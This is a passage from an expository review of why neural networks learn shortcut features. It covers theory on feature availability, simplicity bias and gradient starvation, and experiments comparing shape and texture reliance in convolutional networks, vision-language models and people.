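A small calculation, given here as an illustration, shows where the advantage of an amplified feature comes from. Take a linear classifier whose output is $v \cdot x$, with all its weights $v$ starting at zero, and train it to reduce the squared error. The first step of gradient descent moves $v$ in the direction of the average of $yx$, which is $\alpha_s\mu_s w_s + \alpha_c\mu_c w_c$. Each feature's amplification has now entered once. It enters again when the classifier applies these weights to an input, because the input contains the amplified feature. Random directions in 100 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the output after the first step is roughly proportional to

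$$\alpha_s^2\mu_s z_s + \alpha_c^2\mu_c z_c .$$

Suppose the shortcut has an amplification of 2 and a predictivity of 0.85, while the core feature has an amplification of 1 and a predictivity of 0.90. The shortcut is then initially $4 \times 1.036 / 1.282$, or about 3.2, times as influential as the core feature. Its doubled amplification quadruples its influence, while its lower predictivity reduces that influence by only a fifth.

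A linear classifier later corrects this. As training continues, more of the remaining errors come from examples where the shortcut is misleading, and these push the weights towards the core feature. The classifier can cancel the amplification by halving the weight on the shortcut. Its squared error has no suboptimal local minima, so gradient descent reaches the best linear rule wherever it starts. In the data of Hermann and colleagues, the two features have a correlation of 0.6 within each class. The best rule for such data gives the shortcut about 0.4 times the influence of the core feature, so this ratio falls from 3.2 to about 0.4 during training.

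However, the correction takes time, because learning along the core feature's direction is slower by roughly the square of the amplification ratio, or about 4,000 times slower when the ratio is 64. A linear classifier would still favour the shortcut if its training ended early.

### The neural tangent kernel result

Hermann and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel to explain why nonlinear networks keep the bias. When a network is extremely wide, each weight moves so little during training that the output is almost a linear function of the weights. The trained network then in effect predicts a new input's label from the labels of similar training inputs. The kernel measures this similarity, and the network's architecture determines the kernel before training. Any kernel breaks down into patterns called eigenfunctions, and the trained network's output is a mixture of them.

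The analysis measures a network's sensitivity to a feature by how much the trained function would change if that feature were slightly rescaled. A linear network has only one eigenfunction, so rescaling a feature can change the size of the output but not its form, and the network is equally sensitive to both features. A ReLU network has two eigenfunctions, and rescaling a feature changes their proportions. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product $\alpha\mu$.

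When two features are equally predictive, a ReLU network is always biased towards the more available one. When one is more predictive, availability can still outweigh predictivity. For example, if the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.90, the network is more sensitive to the shortcut once it is amplified more than $1.282/1.036$, or about 1.24, times as much as the core feature.

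The proof relies on large approximations. It covers networks with one very wide hidden layer, which can't build new features during training as ordinary networks do. It assumes the examples in each class lie very close to their average, and it replaces the exact ReLU kernel with a quadratic curve. The difference in sensitivity appears only in the ninth derivative of the measure, so the theorem predicts the direction of the bias but not its size.

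The result for linear networks is also weaker than it sounds. The theorem calls them unbiased because rescaling doesn't change the form of their output, but this doesn't mean they give each feature its proper weight. The linear kernel's only eigenfunction is proportional to $\alpha_s^2\mu_s z_s + \alpha_c^2\mu_c z_c$, the same lopsided rule that the illustration reached after one step. With every example at its class average, that rule makes no errors, so training doesn't correct it. The experiments are better evidence of whether linear networks weight features properly, because their examples were spread widely enough to leave errors that training could correct.

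### Simplicity bias

A feature can also be hard to use because its relation to the label is complicated. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) call a feature simpler if the boundary needed to separate the classes with it has fewer straight pieces. Their simplest feature is positive for one class and negative for the other, so one cut separates them. In a "slab" feature, the classes alternate along the scale. With three slabs, one class occupies the middle and the other both ends, so separating them takes two cuts.

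The paper proves that a one-hidden-layer ReLU network, trained on data with one linear feature and one three-slab feature, learns to depend almost entirely on the linear one. Both features predict the label perfectly, but the weights on the slab feature barely move from their starting values. The proof assumes small random starting weights and a particular loss function, and covers only a few large steps of training.

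The earlier illustration suggests why. A feature's initial influence is proportional to the difference between its averages in the two classes. In a three-slab feature, one class is at 0 and the other is split equally between −1 and +1, so both averages are zero and a linear learner gains nothing from the feature at first. A ReLU network can learn the feature by combining units, but the linear feature removes most of the error before the network can do so.

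Shah and colleagues then tested trained networks by shuffling a feature's values among the examples, which breaks its link to the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex features left it unchanged, even in data with 249 complex features and one simple one. They call this extreme simplicity bias. It also appeared in images that joined a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST to a photograph of a car or truck from CIFAR-10. Four standard convolutional networks used only the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

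In these cases, relying on the simple feature made no difference to ordinary test accuracy, but in another experiment it lowered it. The simple feature was 95% predictive, and each of the seven-slab features was 100% predictive. The networks could reach 100% accuracy when the simple feature was absent, but when it was present they used nothing else and scored about 95% on new data. They still fitted between 98% and 99.9% of the training examples, so they had evidently memorised most of those that the simple feature misclassified, which removed the errors that might have led them to the better features.

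Hermann and Lampinen found a similar trade-off with a linear feature and one that required an exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on and which no weighted sum of the inputs can compute. They kept the predictivity of the exclusive-or feature at 0.9 and raised that of the linear feature. By the time the linear feature's predictivity reached 0.8, the network favoured it.

In both kinds of data, training favoured the feature that a linear decoder could read more accurately from the untrained network. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, colour was easier to decode after training. When shape and texture both did, shape was easier. The other feature sometimes became harder to decode than before training, despite being a perfect predictor. This order of colour, then shape, then texture can't fully explain the behaviour of networks trained on photographs,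 since many of them rely more on texture than on shape.

*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) examines a more realistic case, images classified mainly by texture. Any image can be divided into low-frequency components, which are broad, gradual changes in brightness, and high-frequency components, which carry fine detail. The paper reports that networks learn from a few low-frequency components rather than many high-frequency ones, although the high-frequency ones predict the label better.

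### Gradient starvation

A network first learns features that appear in most examples of a class, and then learns rarer features more slowly. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) calls this process "gradient starvation", and it can keep the slower features from catching up.

The cause is how the usual loss function, cross-entropy, treats examples that the network already classifies correctly. For an example with label $y = \pm 1$ and network output $\hat{y}$, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-y\hat{y}})$, and its gradient with respect to $\hat{y}$ has magnitude $1/(1+e^{y\hat{y}})$. This is close to 1 when the example is badly misclassified, 0.5 when the network is undecided, and about 0.018 when $y\hat{y} = 4$. Suppose a network reaches $y\hat{y} = 4$ on a picture of a cow because of the pasture. The small gradient then scales down the picture's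 effect on all the weights, including those that could have learned the cow's outline.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) defined this formally in *Gradient Starvation*. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if strengthening feature 1 reduces the trained network's response to feature 2, that is, if $dz_2^*/d(s_1^2) < 0$, where $s_1$ is the strength of feature 1 and $z_2^*$ is the trained network's response to feature 2. They prove that this happens when two features of unequal strength overlap slightly across the training examples. As in the kernel result, they treat the network as linear in its weights. Hermann and colleagues point out that "strength" here combines predictivity with availability.

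If confidence causes the starvation, penalising confidence should relieve it. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this on coloured digits by replacing the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. The colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test, and one with the new penalty scored 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained without colour. The penalised network still learned the colour, but it was less confident about it and also learned the digits' shapes. The researchers tuned the penalty using the test conditions, so the score is better evidence about the mechanism than about how well the penalty would work in practice.

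The bias also arises with losses other than cross-entropy. Hermann and colleagues trained their networks with squared error, and the proof by Shah and colleagues uses a loss that drops to exactly zero once an example is classified correctly by a large enough margin. With all of these losses, an example has little or no effect on training once the network fits it.

More recent theory describes when a shortcut gets its lead. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified network with separate parts for the two features, that the shortcut part learns faster at first when

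$$\beta^s(2\alpha-1) > \beta^c .$$

Here $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the shortcut and core features, and $\alpha$ is how often the shortcut agrees with the label. If the shortcut agrees 95% of the time, it needs to be only about 11% stronger than the core feature for gradient descent to favour it. Results like this are one reason some methods weaken the shortcut early in training.

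### The amount of data

The theories so far treat the number of training examples as fixed. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that it helps determine which feature a network will use. They model the network as if it were finding the shortest description of the training labels. The description has two parts, the rule itself and the corrections needed where the rule predicts poorly. For a rule $p$ and $N$ examples, the expected length, leaving out a constant, is

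$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p) ,$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the rule in bits and $D(p)$ is the number of bits per label that its imperfect predictions waste.

With few examples, a short rule wins even if it predicts poorly. With more, the waste accumulates until a longer and more accurate rule is worth its length. The switch comes at

$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{core}} - L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}} - D_{\text{core}}} .$$

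For illustration, suppose the shortcut rule takes 500 bits and wastes 0.3 bits per label, while the core rule takes 5,000 bits and wastes 0.1. The network should then switch to the core rule after $4{,}500/0.2 = 22{,}500$ examples. If the shortcut predicts the labels perfectly, it wastes nothing, and the network will never switch, however much data it is trained on.

Marty and colleagues tested this on digits with a misleading colour and a watermark, a strip of pixels that revealed which source an image came from. Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The watermark experiments also showed that more data can do harm. Because of their bias towards simplicity, networks at first relied on the digit rather than the complicated watermark shortcut, but they switched to the watermark once they had enough examples to make memorising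 its many patterns worthwhile.

The researchers estimated the length of each feature's rule by training networks on that feature alone and measuring how quickly they learned it. The close match therefore shows that how easily a network learns each of two features alone predicts which it will use when both are available, but it does not explain why one is easier to learn. The networks also switched between features gradually, whereas the theory predicts that they drop one entirely when they take up another.

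### Learned but underweighted

Because of starvation and simplicity bias, a network might fail to learn the core feature, or might learn it but hardly use it. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the second is common. The Waterbirds networks, for example, had learned the birds but still relied on the background. The researchers kept every layer except the last, which combines the network's features into an answer, and trained a new last layer on a small set of pictures in which background and bird were unrelated. Performance on mismatched pictures improved greatly.

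They also revisited the joined pictures of Shah and colleagues, along with easier versions in which the lower half was another digit or an item of clothing. When the upper digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the networks misclassified every example in the worst group of mismatched pictures. Yet a decoder trained on the final convolutional layer could identify the lower digit or the clothing with high accuracy. For cars and trucks, the decoder fully succeeded only if the upper digit had predicted the wrong label in at least 1% of the training pictures.

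This is consistent with the results of Shah and colleagues, who examined the networks' outputs and used only perfectly predictive shortcuts. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that, on the same cars and trucks, networks generally do respond to the photographs, judging by the leading components of what they have learned. But some features do disappear. In their exclusive-or experiment, Hermann and Lampinen could reliably decode the harder feature only when the network was using it, and more powerful decoders did little better.

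Retraining the last layer sometimes seemed to help even with data that had the same shortcut. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that this improvement came mainly from better balance in the new data, meaning more equal numbers of each combination of label and shortcut. Retraining gave no improvement when the balance was the same as in the original training data. The problem was therefore largely in the data rather than in how ordinary training had assigned the weights, and correcting the last layer required examples in which the shortcut failed.

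Retraining the last layer also can't separate features that earlier layers have mixed. Many convolutional networks average each feature over the whole picture just before the last layer, which combines evidence from the bird with evidence from the water behind it. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) identifies this averaging as a major limit on last-layer retraining and replaces it with a step that can give some parts of the picture more weight than others. So a new last layer is enough if the core feature is only underweighted, but not if it is entangled with the shortcut or missing.

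### Architecture or gradient descent?

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) show in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* that the bias towards simple features does not come from gradient descent alone, because it also depends on the activation function, the curve that each unit applies to its summed input. They used a program to design this curve. An inner loop trained a network with the current curve, and an outer loop adjusted the curve to improve the network's accuracy on separate validation data.

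They applied this to pictures that combined MNIST digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, either of which predicted the label in training. Networks with ReLUs relied on the digits and did no better than chance when only the photographs were informative. Networks trained in the same way, but with an activation function designed for the photographs, relied on the photographs much more. Designing that function required validation pictures in which only the photograph predicted the label, so someone had to know in advance which feature was wanted. The experiment still shows that changing only the activation function can change which of two features a network relies on.

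Other evidence suggests that gradient descent is not the only cause. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts* describes earlier work in which training methods that don't use gradients also favoured simple solutions. The proposed explanation, the volume hypothesis, is that simple solutions occupy far more of the possible weight settings than complex ones, so almost any search is more likely to find them. Evolution searching the same networks would then have a similar bias. Teney and colleagues found that their new curves made complex functions more common among nearby weight settings, which fits this explanation.

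Teney and colleagues found little to gain from replacing ReLUs for ordinary image classification. When their program started from a ReLU, it produced a slightly smoother version that is already widely used. The new activation functions helped much more on tabular data and on tasks with numerical answers, where a small change in the input can abruptly change the right output. Engineers have chosen activation functions largely by how well they work on standard image datasets, where a network can score well by using a shortcut that also works in the test images.

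Even with the curve designed for photographs, networks that trained for long enough came to rely mainly on the digits. The activation function had changed which feature the network used first, but continued gradient descent led back to the digits as long as they kept predicting the label.

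## Tests of which visual cues trained networks use

Researchers who build artificial data know every feature a network could learn from it. Nobody has such a list for ordinary photographs, so experimenters have to choose which cues to test, and most have chosen shape and texture. Before 2018, the evidence was mixed. Visualisations of the later layers often showed object parts such as wheels, which suggested that networks assembled shapes from pieces. But networks could also classify pictures whose overall shape researchers had destroyed, and they were bad at recognising sketches.

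### The cue-conflict test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) compared how well people and four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet recognised objects. They used 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten from each of 16 everyday categories, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. The animal textures were mostly patches of skin or fur, while those for man-made things often showed many copies of the object, such as bottles side by side. People and networks recognised almost all the pictures in both sets. When the researchers turned the objects into black silhouettes or line drawings, the networks did much worse than people. This result was ambiguous, because the networks had trained only on photographs and might have failed just because these images were unfamiliar.

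The cue-conflict images avoid this problem by keeping the look of a photograph. A program called style transfer makes each one by repeatedly adjusting an image's pixels based on a trained network's activations. The adjustments bring these activations closer to those for an object photograph, which preserves the layout. They also make different features occur together about as often as they do in a texture picture, regardless of where the features are. One resulting image shows a cat with the skin of an elephant.

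Each participant saw an image for 300 milliseconds, followed by visual noise that limited further processing, and then clicked one of 16 category icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture and told participants there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the researchers grouped ImageNet's 1,000 categories into the same 16, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

Researchers calculate shape bias using only the answers that match an image's shape or texture. They usually leave out 80 of the 1,280 images because their shape and texture belong to the same category, which leaves 1,200. Suppose a network names the shape's category for 200 of these, the texture's category for 600, and another category for 400. Its shape bias is 200/(200 + 600), or 25%, although it named the shape's category for only 17% of the images.

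People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. ResNet-50, which many later studies use as their standard network, labelled the cat with elephant skin "Indian elephant". These scores became the best-known evidence that networks and people recognise objects differently.

### Problems with the images and the score

Burgert and colleagues identified three flaws in this test in 2025. First, style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object. A convolutional network adds up local evidence from the whole picture, so a texture that covers all of it has an advantage over a shape that covers only part. To measure this effect, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, removed the texture from the background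 but left it on the object. Shape bias rose consistently across 86 networks, so some of the original "texture bias" came from the texture covering the background in the test images.

The second flaw is that the images mix cues. A texture picture of many bottles contains many small bottle shapes, and style transfer also copies colours and pieces of outline. An answer counted as "texture" may therefore be a response to something else. The third flaw is that the icons showed object outlines, which may have nudged unsure participants towards shape. This effect would have to be very large to account for the human score of 96%, but nobody has measured it.

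Another problem, which may matter more for the human score, is that the textures can be harder to recognise than the shapes. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* describes a study in which 88 people tried to name the shape or the texture in such images. Their answers agreed at 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People are unlikely to choose a texture they cannot identify, so their preference for shape may partly reflect this difference.

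The score also depends on which answers are allowed. In the same paper, convolutional networks that could answer with any of their ImageNet labels recognised an average of 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures. When their answers were restricted to the test's categories, the averages were 20% and 30%. On those averages, shape answers would make up 16% of all shape and texture answers in the first case and 40% in the second.

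The paper proposes a replacement that uses purer shape and texture images and measures how highly a network ranks the right category for each image. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one, and the new score is close to no preference. The new test uses ten categories chosen for their distinctive shapes and ten chosen for their distinctive textures, and it measures how well a network can use each cue when that cue is clear. A balanced score therefore doesn't show which cue the network would follow when the two conflict.

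In a cue-conflict test on small images, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) again found that standard networks mostly followed texture, while networks trained with help from language relied more on shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) adds that the results vary greatly from one object to another, which an average score does not show.

### Removing one cue at a time

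Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict between cues with a suppression test, which weakens one cue at a time. They used 800 photographs from the same 16 categories. They cut each picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the squares to disrupt global shape, and used a six-by-six grid to disrupt local shape, such as the form of a part. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale.

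Twenty people each saw only one version of any picture, for 200 milliseconds, and then chose from a list of category names or pressed a button marked "not clear". The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. CLIP is a network trained to match pictures to captions.

| | Less texture | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
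| People | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXt V2, a newer convolutional network | 92.5 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer | 92.1 | 93.0 | 63.6 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 98.4 |

The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy with reduced texture but only 28% with disrupted local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and depend mainly on local shape. The shuffling result (second column from the right) does count against a purely texture-based account. Each square in the six-by-six grid is about 37 pixels wide and keeps its fine texture, so a network that used only fine texture should have coped well with the shuffling.

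Comparing the columns with each other is riskier because the alterations differ in strength. By the paper's measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling on the finer grid left about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges that might confuse a network. We would therefore expect a larger loss in the shape column even from a network that relied on both cues equally.

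Comparing people and networks within a column is safer, because they faced the same alteration. With less texture, people lost about 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20%. So this network depended on texture much more than people did, whether or not it depended on local shape even more. CLIP lost only 5%, and it kept almost as much accuracy as people when local shape was disrupted. But not all newer networks behave this way. EfficientNet, another convolutional network, kept only 24% of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted.

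### Why preference and loss can differ

The conflict test and the suppression test can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a network adds up evidence for each category, and in an ordinary photograph of a cat the texture gives "cat" 3 units and the shape gives it 2. Other categories get 1 unit each. In a conflict image, the texture's category always beats the shape's, 3 to 2, so the network's shape bias is zero. But if an experimenter removes the texture from the ordinary photograph, the 2 units from the shape are still enough for the right answer, so the suppression test finds no loss of accuracy.

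If similar-looking categories outside the test get 4 units instead of 1, the cat still wins with its full 5 units but loses if either cue is missing, so the network now needs both shape and texture. A conflict test that ignores categories outside its list still gives this network a shape bias of zero. Conflict tests therefore show which cue is stronger, and suppressing a cue shows whether the remaining ones are sufficient. The bird classifier that Kirichenko and colleagues tested was like the first network, because it followed the background but could classify birds without it.

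### Rearranging the same parts

Doshi and colleagues used pictures they call visual anagrams to change the overall shape while keeping the parts. Each consists of 16 squares that form one animal in one arrangement and a different animal in another, whereas shuffling a photograph destroys its shape without creating a new one. An image generator makes the anagrams by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. At every step, it computes how to make the squares look more like, for example, a wolf in the first arrangement and an elephant in the second, then combines the two changes.

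The test has 72 pairs of pictures and nine possible animals. A network gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both animals correctly, and guessing would achieve this about 1.2% of the time. A network that only detects which parts are present cannot tell the two pictures in a pair apart.

Scores varied widely across the 86 networks. ResNet-50 got 16.7% of the pairs right, and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's labels got 23.6%. SigLIP, a vision transformer of similar size trained to match pictures with text, got 77.8%, although the two transformers were about equally accurate on ImageNet. The best networks came close to the human score. The pictures look like paintings, so networks trained only on photographs may have had an extra disadvantage, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

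Doshi and colleagues tested whether a network could identify the animal from the edges where two squares meet, without using the whole animal. They used BagNets, which can combine information only within patches at most 33 pixels wide. The BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%.

A second check used DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from unlabelled pictures and scored 61.1%. Its score fell sharply when the researchers let each patch in the middle layers exchange information only with its near neighbours, but hardly changed when they allowed exchange only with more distant patches. The network's success therefore depended on relations between distant parts of the picture. In ResNet-50, by contrast, two pictures made of the same squares had more similar activations than two pictures of the same animal, all the way to the last layer.

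The anagram score had a correlation of 0.64 with shape bias, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other. Training on pictures with altered textures greatly increased shape bias but barely affected the anagram score. A network can therefore rely less on texture, and so choose shape more often when the two conflict, without getting much better at recognising how parts fit together.

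### Vision-language models

Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) published the first large set of shape-bias scores for vision-language models in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* Most models scored between about 53% and 74% when they chose from a list of categories, well above ResNet-50 but below people. Telling a model to attend to shape or to texture could change its score, but only between 49% and 72%. The models tested included GPT-4V and the first Gemini, which their makers have long since replaced.

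More recent models recognise isolated shapes well. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on 80 of the silhouettes from the 2018 study. People averaged 71.9%, and 34 models were more accurate, including GPT-5.5 (76.2%), Claude Opus 4.8 (78.7%) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (82.3%). The people had seen each silhouette only briefly, so these results don't prove that the models perceive shape better. Only four models overlapped with people in which silhouettes they got wrong as much as people overlapped with one another.

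ResNet-50 scored 73.8% in this study, although the convolutional networks of 2018 had done badly on silhouettes. The difference is probably due to Athreya and Malladi's method, which compared ResNet-50's activations for each silhouette with its average activations for other silhouettes of each category, instead of using the labels it had learned for photographs. The network represented enough of the outline to identify most silhouettes, but its usual output didn't make good use of that information.

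Newer conflict tests cover other cues. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) combined the broad, low-frequency pattern of one photograph with the fine detail of another. People named the object in the broad pattern 79.5% of the time, compared with 44.1% for the larger of two Gemma 4 models, 55.8% for Qwen3.5-9B and 60.4% for InternVL3.5-8B. When the researchers wrote the name of one object across a picture of another, people chose the pictured object 67.5% of the time, and the models' rates fell on both sides of that, from 56.7% to 93.4%.

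Instructions could make these models follow the written word or the object almost perfectly, but had much less effect on the choice between broad pattern and fine detail. Gavrikov and colleagues traced this to the signal that the vision part of the model passes to the language part. Several of the cues that the models did not follow well when instructed were hard to decode from that signal, although the picture contained them. Adding a few trained inputs to the vision part, with all the original weights fixed, raised the share of answers that followed the chosen cue to between 87% and 99%.

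### Shapes hidden in scenes

The largest gap between people and current models appears when the parts of a scene form a second, larger picture. In *GestaltBench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make ordinary scenes whose contents also form an animal or a word. In one image, white ornaments on a bench under cherry trees spell "Faith". In the prompts, they told the models that such letters were present and suggested viewing the picture as if from a distance or while squinting. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on these images and on two other kinds.

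| Target | People | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Best of 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal in sparse black and white patches | 71.4 | 72.9 | 82.4 | 88.2 |
| Animal drawn with text symbols | 68.6 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 47.4 |
| Animal hidden in a scene | 80.0 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Word hidden in a scene | 82.9 | 2.0 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Phrase hidden in a scene | 88.6 | 0.9 | 14.0 | 17.5 |

Models also recognise plain shapes. In *Diagnosing the Reference Gap* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 judged correctly whether a single geometric figure was, say, a parallelogram 95.9% of the time. So the failures on hidden animals and words can't be due to a general inability to use shape. When a model missed a hidden animal, it usually still described the scene correctly. One model described the ornaments that spelled "Faith" as seven white, ornate objects resembling chess pieces, but missed the word.

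The human scores are rough, since seven people gave only 35 answers for each kind of image. The researchers had also discarded images that people couldn't recognise, which favours people. In a separate test, participants had to select every picture in a grid that contained a certain hidden animal. People got the whole grid right only 32% of the time, and the three models tested never did. With hidden words, people got 96% of the grids right and the models again got none. The selection of images can't explain such a large gap for words.

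GPT-4o recognised 47.4% of the animals drawn with symbols, while its successor GPT-5.5 recognised 0.9%, so newer models were not steadily better. The models answered once, without tools, so they could not shrink or blur a picture, which might have brought out the hidden shape. OpenAI and Google have released stronger models than those tested, and these may do better.

The signal from the vision part may be the bottleneck here too. A hidden word stands out in the broad pattern of a picture, a cue that the models in the frequency test often didn't use. But a wrong verbal answer doesn't always mean that the information is missing. In *Anchored, Not Graded*, Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models to judge the slant of a surface from its texture. The models gave only a few values, such as 0 and 45 degrees, whatever the true slant. The researchers suspect that the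 models encode the slant but fail to express it in finer steps.

### Finished systems

All these tests examine a network after training, or a person after many years of seeing. They can show that one system depends on texture more than another, or fails to recognise a pattern that the other recognises easily, but they can't identify the cause because the systems usually differ in several ways. SigLIP and the vision transformer trained on ImageNet's labels have similar architectures, but SigLIP was trained on different pictures, with text instead of category labels. The 54-point gap between their anagram scores could come from either difference or both.

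The two versions of ResNet-50 in the suppression test come closer to a controlled comparison. They share an architecture, so that alone can't explain why one kept 28% of its accuracy with local shape disrupted and the other 62%. But the modern training recipe changed several things at once, including how the pictures varied during training and how long training lasted. People differ from both versions in even more ways. They have an evolved visual system and years of experience watching and handling objects from every side. Their shape bias of 96% could come from any of these differences. To separate these causes, researchers have to control what people, animals and networks experience before the test.

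## People, animals and networks given the same categories to learn

Experimenters can teach people and trained networks new categories and choose how well each cue predicts the category, though they can't erase what either has already learned. *Feature blindness* (Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers, 2022) used this method with adults and convolutional networks.

### Novel objects with two cues

Each picture contained 30 to 55 coloured patches on a white background, arranged in five bars that together looked like one solid object. Each of the five categories had its own arrangement of bars, which the researchers call its shape. The number, size, colour and position of the patches varied from picture to picture, so that no accidental detail would reveal the category.

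Both shape and a second cue predicted the category. Depending on which of the four versions of the experiment was run, the second cue was a patch of a certain colour at a certain place, the colour of one bar, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole object. Twenty-five people did each version. They saw 300 training pictures for one second each, and after each picture they guessed the category and were told the right answer. Between blocks of training, they classified new pictures without feedback. Some of these had both cues, some combined the shape of one category with the second cue of another, and some had only one cue. The table shows the accuracy to expect from different learners. When the cues conflict, the shape's category is scored as correct.

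| What the learner uses | Both cues | Cues in conflict | Shape only | Second cue only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | high | high | high | low |
| The second cue | high | low | low | high |
| Both | high | medium | high | high |

When both cues predicted the category perfectly, people used shape in every version except the one with whole-object colour. In those three versions, they scored 20% to 24% on pictures with only the second cue, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The network, a ResNet-50, relied more on the second cue in all four versions, though in three of them it also learned something about shape.

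The researchers then made shape less reliable. Only 80% of the training pictures had a category's shape, and the rest had bars scattered at random. The second cue was still right every time. People kept using shape in the same three versions and again scored at chance when tested on the second cue alone. The network now relied almost entirely on the second cue.

Whole-object colour gave a different result. When both cues predicted the category perfectly, 12 people relied on shape and 13 on colour. In a new group, for whom shape was less reliable, 7 relied on shape and 18 on colour. People may respond to how well a cue predicts the category when both cues are easy for them, but with groups this small the difference could be due to chance. Hardly anyone used both cues, although a statistical model with no prior preferences learned both from the same kind of training.

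People lost little accuracy by relying on shape. Someone who used only shape would be right on the 80% of training pictures that had one and would guess correctly on a fifth of the rest, or 84% overall. Shape was sometimes absent in training but never misleading, so people had less reason to switch than a learner whose preferred cue points to the wrong answer.

Like the networks that Hermann and colleagues tested, people favoured the less predictive cue, presumably because it was more available to them. People and networks may both tend to use the easier cue but differ in which cues are easy for them.

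### Cues that people can see but not use

A further experiment supports this reading, because it removed shape. Malhotra and colleagues scattered the bars in every training picture, left one cue that perfectly predicted the category, and tested ten people on each cue. After 500 training pictures, people who had to use whole-object colour scored 98.7% on new pictures, and those who had to use patch size scored 52.4%. Those who needed the colour of one bar scored 21.5% and those who needed the coloured patch 17.5%, so neither group had learned its cue. The network learned all four cues.

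Poor eyesight does not explain people's failure with the patch. In a pilot study, people who looked at a highlighted patch and then clicked on the same position in a second picture typically missed by only a quarter of a patch's width.

In the last experiment, the researchers told people which kind of cue mattered, showed them examples with the cue highlighted, tripled the viewing time to three seconds and raised the bonus for good performance. People still scored at chance with the patch and with the colour of one bar. If they had failed only because they expected shape to matter, being told what to look for should have helped.

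Malhotra and colleagues suggest that memory limits people's learning. To learn which bar colour goes with a category, a person might have to remember five colours from each picture and compare them with the colours in earlier pictures of the same category. Networks have no comparable limit, and other researchers have trained them to sort huge numbers of random noise patterns into 1,000 arbitrary categories, which no person could do.

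People do learn some local features. *Fragment-Based Learning of Visual Object Categories in Non-Human Primates* reports that macaques learning new object categories also learned informative pieces of the objects, although they could have done the task using whole objects. It also describes an earlier experiment in which people learned such pieces. The monkeys' performance depended on how relevant a piece was to the task, and they did not consistently connect irrelevant pieces with a category, even when the pieces were visually interesting. A piece of an object may be easier to learn than a coloured patch because it is part of the object's form.

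### What earlier training changes

The ResNet-50 had been pretrained on ImageNet, but networks trained from random weights showed the same pattern. The researchers also tested a network trained on a version of ImageNet with altered textures, which Geirhos and colleagues had made to encourage the use of shape. This network used shape more than the first network did, but it still preferred the second cue when that cue was more predictive, even if the researchers trained only its last layer.

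The result with fixed layers helps explain why the preference was so fragile. Only the last layer could change, so the earlier layers must still have carried information about patch size, colour and the other cues. Training had made the network favour shape without removing that information.

Malhotra and colleagues conclude that shape bias has different sources in people and networks. There is good evidence that the bias behaves differently in the two when a new task rewards another cue. The evidence on where the human bias comes from is weaker, because all the participants were adults. *The representation of object concepts across the brain* (2025), a study of macaques, notes that shape identifies natural objects better than colour does. The study had to use artificial objects to make the two cues equally informative. Adults have had decades of evidence in favour of shape, and intensive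 teaching of new categories can produce a shape bias in very young children. The human bias could therefore be learned, inherited or both.

### Testing networks as psychologists test children

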